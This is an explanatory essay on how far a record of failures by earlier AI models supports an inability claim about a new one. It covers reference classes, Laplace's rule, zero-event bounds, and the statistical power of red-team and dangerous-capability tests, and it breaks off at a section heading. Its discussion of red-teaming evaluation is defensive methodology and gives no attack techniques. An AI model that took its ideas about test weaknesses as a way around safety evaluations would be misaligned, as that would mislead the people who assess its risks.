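# Inferring what a new AI system can do from what others have failed to do

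## The form of the argument and its terms

People often infer that a new artificial intelligence (AI) system will probably fail at a task because every earlier system has failed at it. This inference matters most when the task is dangerous, such as breaking into a company's network without human help, because a developer may release the system on the ground that it cannot cause the harm. Safety researchers call that justification an inability argument. People reason the same way when less is at stake, such as when a buyer doubts a vendor's claim because no product has yet lived up to a similar one.

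An invented example shows the parts of the reasoning. Testers have given one task to 40 AI models, and none of the 40 has done it. A 41st model arrives, and nobody has tested it yet. Someone then argues:

1. No observed member of class R has capability C.
2. The new system X belongs to R.
3. So X probably lacks C.

X is the 41st model and C is the ability to do the task. R is the reference class, the group of cases whose record is used to judge the new one. In the example, R might be "AI models" or something much narrower. The first line states a record of failure, and the rest of the argument depends on which cases that record applies to.

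### From the sample to the class, and from the class to the new case

The three lines leave out an intermediate conclusion, that almost no member of R has C. Getting to it from the first line requires generalizing from the 40 tested models to every model in the class, including those nobody tested. Getting from there to the third line requires a statistical syllogism, an argument from what is true of most members of a class to a conclusion about one particular member. Philosophers also call this direct inference. Thorn gives an example in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*. If 5% of dogs have fleas, and Flint is the neighbour's dog, one may in some circumstances put the chance that Flint has fleas at 0.05.

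The generalization can be wrong while the step to the new case is sound, or the reverse. If whoever counted the fleas visited only well-kept dogs at a show, the 5% is wrong for dogs in general, and the estimate for Flint is wrong even if Flint is an ordinary dog. If the count is right but Flint sleeps in a barn full of infested cats, the generalization holds but the step to Flint fails. Similarly, the testers of the AI models may have tried only small, cheap ones, or they may have drawn a fair sample of the class and then met a 41st model built in a new way. Better-chosen tests of existing models can fix the generalization, but more testing of old models won't show that the new one resembles them.

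The English logician John Venn wanted to keep the two moves separate for a related reason. On his account, we use induction to decide whether we may extend an observed proportion to a whole class, and only then use probability to work out what follows. He thought the grounds of the two were too different to fit in a single system. He therefore rejected the rule of succession, Laplace's formula for the chance that an unbroken run of like cases will continue with the next one, because it combines both steps in one calculation.

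The conclusion includes the word "probably" because the argument generalizes from a record of failures. If no member of R could possibly have C, the conclusion about X would be certain. A few mathematical results are that strong. Alan Turing, for example, proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Without such a proof, a record of failures supports only a claim about the proportion of R's members that have C. If that proportion is q, and nothing we know sets X apart from the rest of R, then the probability that X has C is q. Forty straight failures suggest that q is small (a few per cent, on the simplest assumptions).

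### The reference class problem

X belongs to many classes, and q differs between them. Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that any individual has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. He imagined a John Smith, aged 30, who lives in India and has cancer. With made-up figures, 98 in 100 men of Smith's age survive another year, 90 in 100 residents of India do, and 20 in 100 men with cancer do. All three statistics can be true, yet they give three different chances of survival for Smith. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class.

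Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which one has reliable statistics. Thorn reconstructs this advice in two parts. Knowing that a proportion u of class R has some property, and that an individual belongs to R, gives a reason to assign probability u to that individual having the property. That reason no longer holds if one also knows that the individual belongs to a smaller class within R where the proportion is different. For example, someone who knows how often dachshunds have fleas, and that Flint is a dachshund, should use the figure for dachshunds instead of the one for all dogs.

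The need for reliable statistics, however, favors a wider class, because each added detail makes the class more like the case in question but leaves fewer members to count. Venn's practical rule was to widen the class until the gain in numbers no longer made up for the loss in similarity. Small numbers are a real constraint for a new AI model, since the class "large models that this developer released this year" may have two or three members.

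Sometimes neither class contains the other. Venn supposed that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and benefits nine in ten consumptives, and asked what to tell a consumptive Englishman. We can't work this out from the figures alone. Reichenbach advised withholding judgement in such cases until more data came in. Thorn thinks we can often say a little more: if one class gives 0.4, an overlapping class gives 0.6 and nothing else is relevant, it seems reasonable to place the probability somewhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

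Taken literally, the preference for narrow classes also leads to absurd results. The narrowest class contains only the case itself, so the proportion is either zero or one, which is no help to anyone who does not yet know which. The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed stating proportions as ranges and letting a narrower class override a broader one only when the broader class's range does not fit inside the narrower one's. For example, if a quarter of Californians have degrees, and all one knows about southern Californians is that the share is between 10% and 40%, Kyburg's rule keeps a quarter as the estimate for a southern Californian. Thorn accepts the general approach but argues that Kyburg's test, like two later rivals, allows some inferences that it should block.

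A dishonest or careless arguer can also choose the members of a class by their outcomes. Take the class made up of Flint and all dachshunds that died before the age of twelve. It is narrow, it contains Flint, and almost none of its members reach twelve, but it is no basis for predicting Flint's lifespan. The AI counterpart would be "the 41st model and every model that has failed the task". Few people would say this so openly, but a class described as "mere text predictors" can work in much the same way if the speaker withdraws the label from any model that succeeds.

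Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every informative interpretation of probability meets some version of the problem, not only the one that defines probability as frequency. Someone who counts equally possible cases must choose how to divide up the possibilities. Someone who treats probability as support from evidence must say which evidence, and someone who treats it as a physical tendency must say what kind of set-up has the tendency. Those who treat it as personal confidence avoid the problem only by allowing almost any consistent set of opinions, and then probability gives no guidance about what to expect. Hájek proposed treating every probability as relative to a condition, such as the chance that X has C *given that* X is a language model, or given that a certain company built it. On this view, there is no single true number to look for.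 He conceded that choosing the condition is still difficult in practice.

Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, remarks that the right reference class seems to depend on all the relevant evidence, but that it is unclear which evidence is relevant without appeal to probabilities. Thorn is more optimistic, holding that critics who call the reference class problem fatal rarely do more than describe it, and that Hájek's doubts about direct inference rest on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version. For the 41st model, the sensible reading is that anyone who cites a statistic should also give a reason, relevant to the task, for choosing its reference class.

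### One model, several records

Real measurements show how much the choice can matter. METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimates each model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. In January, METR (2026) released a comparison of old and new estimates, with new values for seven language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. Three are from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. Five date from 2025 and were frontier models, at or near the highest general capability of their time. Two thresholds, chosen only for illustration, sort the seven models as follows.

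| Reference class | Models | Horizon of at least two hours | Horizon of at least four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven language models | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic's models | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI's models | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Frontier models of 2025 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

If OpenAI had released another model the next day, someone predicting whether it would reach four hours could have placed it in several classes. No OpenAI model had reached four hours. Among language models, or frontier models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already had, with an estimate of 320 minutes. The new model would also have been a piece of software, like payroll programs and chess engines, and almost no software could attempt the tasks at all.

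Small errors could change the counts. The estimated horizon for OpenAI's o3 is only one minute over two hours, with a confidence interval from 74 to 201 minutes, and METR corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026. The counts also went out of date quickly. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list of results, included a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

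### Earlier models, humans and past technologies

Debates about AI draw on three broad sorts of reference class. The first is earlier models, which are the most similar to a new one because they often share its basic design and have been given the same tests. But if no tested model has done something, an untested one still might have. METR tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it said it had no time horizon for three recent ones, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

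Someone may argue that a machine will not manage a feat because no person ever has. An AI model is not a human, so the second premise, that the new system belongs to the class that has failed, is false unless the class is widened to something like "whatever solves problems by reasoning". The arguer then has to defend the wider class. METR also uses people as a reference, grading its tasks by how long they take professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. This practice does not assume that machines and people share the same limits. METR describes AI abilities as uneven relative to human ones and expects time horizons across economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. How hard a task is for people is therefore a loose guide to how hard it will be for a model.

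People usually cite past technologies, such as steam power, electricity and the computer, in claims about consequences. They argue, for example, that no earlier invention escaped its makers' control, so this one will not. These technologies form a small class and have little in common. Such arguments also tend to shift from what a system can do to what happened after people adopted it, and the history of adoption is weak evidence about whether a particular model can do a particular task.

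### Capability, performance and elicitation

The first premise is that no observed member of R *has* the capability, but testers observe only that no member *showed* it. A capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, while performance is what it did on a given occasion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and concludes that a system can fail at a task and still have the underlying competence.

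*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists chance variation in a model's output, ambiguous wording in the question and errors by the software that reads the answer among the causes of failure. It therefore treats one failed item as an observation that still needs a diagnosis. METR's results show chance variation clearly. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A tester who tried one of those mixed tasks only once could have recorded either a success or a failure.

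Elicitation means drawing out a system's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. METR does this on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. It chooses a harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions) and fixes failures unrelated to ability. Then it runs the model six times on each task in the main set. The choice of harness can affect the result. When METR ran the same tasks on two testing systems, o3's horizon was 94 minutes on one and 78 on the other, which METR took as reasonable evidence that o3 was somewhat sensitive to the harness. The effect was modest, and it nearly vanished on the newer set of tasks.

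It is harder to show that a system lacks a capability than to show that it has one, because a single success shows that the system can do the task at least sometimes, while a system that fails might still succeed with other prompts or tools. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) listed as open questions how to prove that a model lacks a capability without testing every possible input, and how to distinguish a model that lacks a capability from one that has it but did not use it. The 40 failures in the invented example are failures of performance, and how much evidence they provide about capability depends on how hard the testers tried.

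### Four answers about the 41st model

Some people hold that the failures of 40 models are good evidence that the 41st will fail too, and that anyone who expects an exception must give a reason. Others reply that a new kind of system does not belong in the same class as the earlier models, so their failures have little bearing on it. A narrower approach compares the new model's test scores with those of a model whose risks someone has already assessed, and judges the new model by the difference. The most demanding view is that only careful tests of the 41st model can settle what it can do.

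## How much a run of failures proves

Suppose for now that the 40 models that failed in the invented example are a fair sample of their class, with no successes left out, and that each test was good enough to bring out the ability if it was there. The chance that the 41st model can do the task still differs from the chance that at least one model in the class can. People who cite a run of failures often treat the two as the same.

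### From 40 failures to a probability

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the standard estimate for the next case. He started by treating every value of q, the share of the class that can do the task, as equally plausible, from 0 to 1. The probability that 40 models drawn from the class all fail is (1 − q)⁴⁰, which is about 45% if q is 2%, 13% if q is 5%, and 1.5% if q is 10%. The failures therefore count heavily against large values of q and only slightly against small ones. Averaging all values of q, weighted by these probabilities, gives 1/42, or 2.4%, as the estimated chance that the next model drawn from the class can do the task.

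The general formula is the rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next case succeeds is 1/(n + 2). *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) explains the formula by adding two imaginary observations from before the testing began, one success and one failure. With 40 failures, the record then has 42 observations, one of which is a success, so the chance is 1/42.

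This works only if we can treat the 41st model like any of the earlier ones. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. That is a big assumption about AI models, because later ones tend to be more capable.

The same reasoning is much less comforting about the class as a whole. Suppose the class has 100 models, of which 40 have failed and 60 are untested. The 41st model fails with probability 41/42. If it does fail, the 42nd fails with probability 42/43, and so on up to the 100th, at 100/101. Multiplying these fractions cancels everything except 41/101, so the chance that all 100 models lack the capability is about 41%. In general, after n of N models have failed, the chance that all N lack the capability is (n + 1)/(N + 1).

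After seeing 40 of 100 models fail, someone who starts from Laplace's assumptions should be about 98% sure that the next model can't do the task, but should also think it more likely than not that at least one of the untested 60 can. To be 95% sure that no model in the class can do it, they would need to see 95 of the 100 fail. "No AI can do this" is a much stronger claim than "this AI probably can't", and on these assumptions 40 failures are far from enough to support it.

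### How common the ability could still be

People who would rather not assign starting probabilities can ask how large q could be before 40 straight failures became surprising. Setting (1 − q)⁴⁰ equal to 0.05 gives a q of 7.2%. If more than 7.2% of models could do the task, a run of 40 failures would happen less than one time in 20. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the general formula for this upper bound as 1 − α^(1/n), where n is the number of failures and α is the chance of error one will accept.

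By the rule of three, the 95% bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 40 failures, that gives 7.5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to doctors for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done an operation 40 times without a disaster can't tell the next patient that there is no risk, because the record is also consistent with a disaster rate of several per cent.

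A count of zero successes means little until we know how large the search was. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) makes the same point about counts of rare words, where the reader needs to know how much text the count covers.

The 7.2% is the highest value of q that the record doesn't rule out, not the best estimate of q or the chance that the 41st model will succeed. Anyone who uses it as an estimate in a later calculation will overstate the risk, perhaps badly. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution may backfire in this way, and advises stating honestly what one believed before seeing the data.

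### What one believed beforehand

That advice matters because the starting belief, or prior, can change the answer more than the 40 failures do. Even priors meant to express ignorance give different answers. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to Laplace's, places more weight on values of q near 0 and 1 and gives the 41st model a 1.2% chance, about half of Laplace's figure.

Davidson raised a more serious problem with Laplace's rule while estimating when researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He pointed out that if each year since 1956 counts as a trial, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within the first ten, which nobody should have believed in 1956. The answer also depends on the length of a trial. The chance over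 ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

Laplace's rule has the same problem with the 41 models. It implies that, before anyone ran a test, the first model had an even chance of being able to do the task, and there was a 91% chance that at least one of the first ten could. Those odds are hard to defend for breaking into a company's network without help, though they might be reasonable for an easy task.

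Davidson's replacement lets us choose the starting point. If the first trial has a chance f of succeeding, then after n failures the next trial has a chance of 1/(1/f + n). Another setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, and this formula uses his preferred value. Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. Setting it to 1/1000 gives 1/1040, or about 0.1%, after 40 failures. Davidson favoured values between 1/1000 and 1/100 for a year of AGI research, though he thought his arguments for that range were fairly weak. In the invented example, 1/1000 only represents the view that the task is very hard.

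The tests barely changed the estimate of someone with this view, from 0.1% to 0.096%. They are confident that the 41st model will fail, but they were nearly as confident before the first test, so they can't fairly cite the 40 failures as their main reason. Someone who started at 50% could, because all of their confidence came from the failures.

None of these priors gives any probability to a strict law, meaning a reason why no member of the class could ever do the task. Suppose we give such a law a probability of one half and use Laplace's prior for the other half. Forty straight failures were certain if the law holds but had only a 1/41 chance if it doesn't, so the odds in favour of the law are now 41 to 1, and its probability is 41/42. The 41st model can succeed only if the law is false, which has a probability of 1/42, and its chance of success would then also be 1/42. Its overall chance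 of success is therefore 1/1764, or about 0.06%.

A weaker initial belief in the law also has a large effect. In his central estimate, Davidson gave 10% of the initial weight to AGI being impossible. Giving the law the same 10% in the invented example would put the 41st model's chance of success at 0.4%.

| Belief before any tests | Chance that the 41st model succeeds | Chance that none of the 100 models can do the task |
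|---|---|---|
| Every share equally plausible (Laplace) | 2.4% | 41% |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.2% | 63% |
| Davidson's formula, f = 1/100 | 0.7% | 70% |
| Davidson's formula, f = 1/1000 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 10% on a strict law, the rest on Laplace's prior | 0.4% | 89% |
| 50% on a strict law, the rest on Laplace's prior | 0.06% | 99% |

Every row uses the same 40 failures. Two people can agree on every test result and still differ by a factor of about 40 in the probability they give the next model of succeeding, and testing more old models would only slowly bring their estimates together. They would do better to argue about whether there is any reason to believe that no model can do the task. When Laplace applied his rule to whether the sun will rise tomorrow, he added that the probability is far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. A known limit on what a type of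 system can compute would similarly justify more confidence that the next AI model of that type will fail. Without such a reason, giving a 50% probability to "no model can" is just a strong opinion, and a single real success would refute that claim.

### Models that fail together

The calculations so far treat each failure as a separate piece of evidence, but eight models from one developer may share a design and most of their training data. If one of them lacks an ability, the others probably lack it for the same reason.

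Suppose the 40 models belong to five families of eight, with a correlation of 0.5 between members of the same family. Once one model has failed, each other model in its family is half as likely to succeed as before. A second failure in the family is therefore less surprising than the first and provides less evidence.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. Here it is 1 + 7 × 0.5, or 4.5. Dividing 40 by 4.5 gives an effective sample of about nine independent models. Using that in the exact formula raises the upper bound on q from 7.2% to about 29%.

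The 29% is a rough guide. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) warns against using an effective sample size in the exact formula, which is meant for a whole number of independent trials. She recommends modelling the dependence directly, such as with a beta-binomial distribution, in which each family has its own success rate. For the five families, that gives an upper bound of about 21%. With either method, the bound is roughly three or four times as high as it looked.

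Testing more models from the same five families hardly helps. If the correlation within each family is 0.5, the effective number of independent models cannot exceed ten, even with a thousand models per family. Testing one model from each of five new families would raise that number more than testing any number of additional models from the original five.

Dependence can also make the record more informative about a particular new model. If the 41st model is the ninth member of a tested family, the family's eight earlier failures are direct evidence about it, and the beta-binomial calculation puts its chance of success at only a ninth of the class rate. If it comes from a new family, its chance is the full class rate, and there is little evidence about that rate. The correlation of 0.5 is invented. The real value would differ for every task, and someone who cites 40 failures should have some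 idea of what it is.

### One model, tried many times

Testers often have a record of many attempts by a single model instead. If that model fails at 40 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is again 7.2%. This bound applies only to that model and gives no information about how many other models have the ability.

Forty models can each fail a task once even if all of them are able to do it. If each one succeeds on 5% of attempts, the chance that all 40 fail is still about one in eight. Their record would then look like good evidence that few models can do the task, even though all of them sometimes can.

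An unreliable ability matters when someone can keep trying. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, if the attempts are independent. Testers of dangerous abilities therefore want to rule out very low success rates, which takes many trials.

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, asks how much a clean result should change our minds in red-team evaluation, where testers act as attackers and try to get harmful output from a model. A clean result is evidence against risk only to the extent that we would have expected the testers to find something if the model were risky. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the clean result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. We multiply our prior odds that the model is risky by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the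 odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero almost rules out the risky case.

For n independent trials with no harmful output, the ratio is [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ, where p₁ is the harm rate of a risky model and p₀ that of an acceptable one. Kaur sets p₀ at half of p₁ because safety reports most often claim an improvement of that size. Her main example uses 520 trials, the number of prompts in AdvBench, a popular test suite.

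If the risky rate is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, and someone who thought it 50% likely that the model was risky should now think it 43% likely. That is a small change for 520 tests. If the risky rate is 1 in 100, the ratio is about 0.07, and the 50% falls to 7%. The results differ because a model that does harm once in 1,000 trials would get through 520 of them without doing harm 59% of the time, while a model that does harm once in 100 would do so only 0.5% of the time.

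A success rate of 1 in 1,000 is hard to distinguish from one of 1 in 2,000 with any test. When the claim is that a model can't do something, the natural alternative is a rate of zero, and the likelihood ratio is then the chance that a capable model would fail every time. Over 520 trials, that chance is 0.59 for a model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and 0.005 for one with a rate of 1 in 100. The trials are more informative in this comparison, but they are still weak evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000, though strong evidence against 1 in 100.

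The number of clean trials needed grows in proportion as the rate falls. These are Kaur's figures, again comparing each rate with half of it, except in the second row, which needs no comparison:

| What the clean result should achieve | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is risky | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Leave a model with this rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
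| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

How far the odds need to fall depends on the stakes. Kaur describes a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator must cut the odds to a hundredth, which takes more than 92,000 clean trials for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

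Kaur finds that, at a rate of 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 trials carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run of the same length with one harmful output. This is easy to misread, because both results count in the model's favour, as Kaur notes in her discussion. A risky model at that rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 trials, and an acceptable one between two and three, so even one is fewer than expected from either. The comparison concerns how often a model does harm, not whether it can do the task at all, which one verified success would all but settle.

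### Whether current tests are large enough

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites. She first calculated each suite's chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% in one model to 0.5% in another. The chance ranged from 15% for the smallest suite, with 250 prompts, to 59% for the largest, with 2,100, and was 23% for AdvBench. Reaching 80%, a common standard, would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

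The suites did better on questions about a single model. Seven of the eight have at least 299 prompts, enough to make it unlikely that a model with a 1% harm rate would pass them all. None has the 2,995 needed to do the same for a rate of 1 in 1,000. Kaur concludes that such tests are useful for common harms and nearly useless for rare, catastrophic ones, which seems right.

The audit is narrower than it may sound, because Kaur assumed the harm rates and took only the number of prompts from each suite. The suites also measure different things. One checks whether a model wrongly refuses safe requests, and another tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

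Kaur's calculations also require approximately independent trials and a fixed rule for scoring them. Prompts written from the same template break the independence assumption, just as models from the same family do. She gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report did not include the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore calculate a rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is more relevant to users because they receive individual responses.

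The formula also applies to skilled attackers if a whole campaign counts as one trial, even when the expert sends 100 messages and adapts each to the last reply. If the expert would succeed against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is risky to a ninth of what they were. Kaur calculates that an ordinary set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to do the same at a rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the expert would succeed against 90% of both kinds, a failure would not help us tell them apart.

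To establish the 90% figure, testers need to try the procedure on a model they already know has the ability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the procedure works on them. The missing figure also matters for the 40 models. If the tests reveal the ability in only half of the models that have it, the upper bound on the share of capable models doubles from 7.2% to 14.4%.

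*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats the question as a hypothesis test. Testers choose a worrying success rate, and they may call the capability absent only if the results let them reject every rate at or above it. To limit the chance of wrongly calling it absent to 5%, they need 59 failures in a row to reject success rates of 5% or more, and 299 to reject rates of 1% or more.

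Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results had too little statistical power to support the policy claims attached to them. To take an invented example, a company might claim that its model succeeds less than 1% of the time and cite 40 failed attempts. The claim may be true, but 40 failures are too few to establish it, because a model that succeeds exactly 1% of the time would also fail all 40 attempts about two times in three.

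Testers can save effort with a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. They keep a running score of how well the results fit a worrying success rate compared with a lower one. Each failure moves the score a little towards the lower rate, each success moves it sharply back, and the testers stop when the score crosses a line set in advance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. Setting the line in advance is essential because, as *The Statistical Compass* explains, an analyst who repeatedly applies an ordinary 5% test as data come in will raise a false alarm more than 5% of the time.

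Testing for several dangerous abilities requires even more trials, because each test is another chance to be wrong. The simplest correction that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi consider divides the permitted error by the number of abilities. For ten abilities and a 1% threshold, each ability then needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. These calculations assume that the trials are independent. A low success rate on the test is reassuring only if the test resembles the conditions in which people will use the model.

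### Tasks with several steps

Many of the most dangerous tasks require an AI agent (a system that takes actions with tools) to complete several steps in order. Agents rarely complete the whole task, so testers often set up the situation at the start of each step and run the agent from there. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what it means if all of these runs fail.

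Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a real record from a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues. Two of Google's early Gemini models each had ten unguided runs at each of the four steps of a task called "Implement paper", and each model failed all 40 of its runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts, each being one try at one step, an agent with this record could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

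If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record covers at least 169 attempts according to a formula, or 185 according to a more exact computer calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the record covers only 10.

The gap is so wide because an agent that starts over after each failure needs four successes in a row, while an agent that keeps its progress needs only four in total. When the success rate p at each step is small, the chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly B × p⁴ if the agent has to start over and (Bp)⁴/24 if it doesn't. Doubling the number of attempts therefore doubles the risk for an agent that starts over, but multiplies it by 16 for one that keeps its progress. For a million attempts and a permitted risk of 1 in 10,000, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues find that about 1,200 failed test runs would be enough if failures erase all progress, and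 that about 16 million would be necessary if they erase none.

Multiplying separate upper bounds for the steps gives a needlessly high overall bound. If each of four steps has failed ten times out of ten, the 97.5% upper bound on success at each step is about 31%, and multiplying the four bounds puts the chance of four successes in a row at up to 1 in 110. Taking the 40 failures together gives a bound of about 1 in 16,600, because 40 failures would be very unlikely if every step had a 31% chance of success. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes the same problem in medicine, where combining rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism.

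The figures of 169 and 10 depend on assumptions that no one can check from the test runs. The agent must have no way to skip a step or reach the goal by another route, and its chance of success at each step must never be higher in real use than in testing, whatever has happened before. This second condition would fail if the agent learned from its failures, or if a hidden cause affected every attempt in the same way. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent has some knowledge that makes every step easy, and it always fails without that knowledge. It then has a 10% chance of completing two steps, where independent attempts would give 1%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates built from separate steps can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

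## The view that the record should be trusted

Someone who expects the 41st model to fail because the first 40 did can appeal to a long line of psychological research. In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied why people forecast badly and concluded that perhaps the main reason was that they neglect the results of similar cases. People planning a project tend to think about its details, such as the steps, the staff and the likely obstacles. Psychologists call this the inside view. Taking the outside view means setting those details aside and looking at how similar projects turned out.

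In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks people overuse the outside view, describes one of the standard results. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, and on average finished one day before. They already had the information they needed for a better forecast, because when asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it "one day before".

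Reference class forecasting is a procedure for doing this. The forecaster finds a class of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project within that distribution. In 2004, planners estimated that a new tram line in Edinburgh would cost £320 million. Reviewers who looked at earlier projects calculated that a budget of £400 million would have an 80% chance of being enough, and warned that even this was probably too low. The tram opened three years late and cost £776 million, or £628 million in 2004 prices, so the reviewers' figure was closer than the planners' but still far too low.

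Most of these errors were in the same direction, because people were too optimistic about their own plans. The closest parallel in AI is a developer who expects a new product to succeed where all others have failed. It is less clear that the same bias affects a safety tester who worries that a model might have a dangerous ability.

### Hanson on the exceptional AI

The economist Robin Hanson has used the outside view against predictions of an exceptional AI since at least 2008, but he still expects growth to speed up sharply. In a June 2008 post, he counted perhaps four past shifts to much faster growth, which came with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Extrapolating from these, he expected the next shift to bring an economy that doubles every week or two. In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) was more cautious about the speed. He predicted that sometime in the next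 few centuries, after a transition lasting roughly a decade, output might double every few months or faster, compared with about every 15 years now.

Hanson objects to a more specific scenario, often called "foom", in which a small AI project finds one very powerful innovation and outgrows the rest of the world economy before anyone can copy it. He points out that innovations have nearly always been tiny compared with the world economy. Even when farming and industry arrived, which he counts among the three biggest innovations in history, large parts of the world grew together.

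In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson put the chance of this scenario at much less than 1%, because it combines several things that have each been rare. The advance must be unusually large, it must improve abilities across the board, and one project must keep it secret for a long time. If each of these were true of one technology in ten (an illustrative figure, not Hanson's) and they were independent, only one technology in 1,000 would have all three. But their independence is doubtful, because a technology that improves abilities across the board might also advance in larger steps and give its owner more reason to keep it secret. The combination would then be less rare than this calculation suggests.

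Others who share this general outlook are more sceptical of superintelligence than Hanson. A 2013 post on Econlib, an economics site, said it was surprising that he found the idea plausible at all, since "observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination".

### Who has to prove what

Hanson expects people to claim that their case is special and the record doesn't apply to it, as many did during the dotcom boom when they said the old economic rules no longer held. He would put the burden of proof on them. In *An Outside View of AI Control*, for example, he assumes that different kinds of social change will speed up together unless someone gives a specific reason to expect otherwise.

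One argument for trusting the record is that most claimed exceptions to it fail. According to Hanson, public anxiety about automation has flared up about every three decades since at least the 1930s. Each time, impressive demonstrations led many people to fear, wrongly, that machines would soon take over all human work.

Every case also has some feature that no earlier case had, so anyone who wants to make an exception can find a reason for it. Thinking about the details can even make a forecast worse. In another experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people who planned exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who were only asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

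Good evidence that a new system is an exception can still leave the claim probably false. Suppose that one in 50 claimed exceptions is real, and that someone offers an argument that is five times as likely to be available for a real exception as for a false one. The argument raises the odds from 1:49 to 5:49, so the chance that this exception is real is about 9%. To make the odds even, the evidence would have to be 49 times as likely for a real exception as for a false one. A verified success at the task would easily meet that standard, but a description of the model's new design might not.

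The size of the burden of proof depends on how well we know the one-in-50 figure, and Hanson's record of automation scares is short. At one scare every three decades since the 1930s, there were about three before the present one. Laplace's rule would then give the next scare a 20% chance of being right, and the 95% upper bound on the share of such scares that are right is 63%. Three failed predictions justify some scepticism, but not a heavy burden of proof.

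One of Hanson's forecasts also shows the danger of relying on so few cases. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that the AI boom of the time did not look different from earlier ones, and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Nobody can judge the second claim yet. The first now looks wrong, because by May 2026 the best models had become too capable for METR's software tasks to measure well, and no earlier boom produced anything similar.

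The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. This affects how a developer should act on the probability that the 41st model can do the task, but not the probability itself. At an estimate of 2.4%, the developer should expect that the model can't do the task, but should still test it before release if the task is breaking into hospital networks.

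Hanson answers that precaution has downsides too. He says that rules inspired by nightmare scenarios have kept nuclear power from reaching most of its potential for seventy years, and he fears the same for AI. This is a serious argument against halting AI development, but a much weaker one against spending another few weeks on tests.

### Claims that no record can count against

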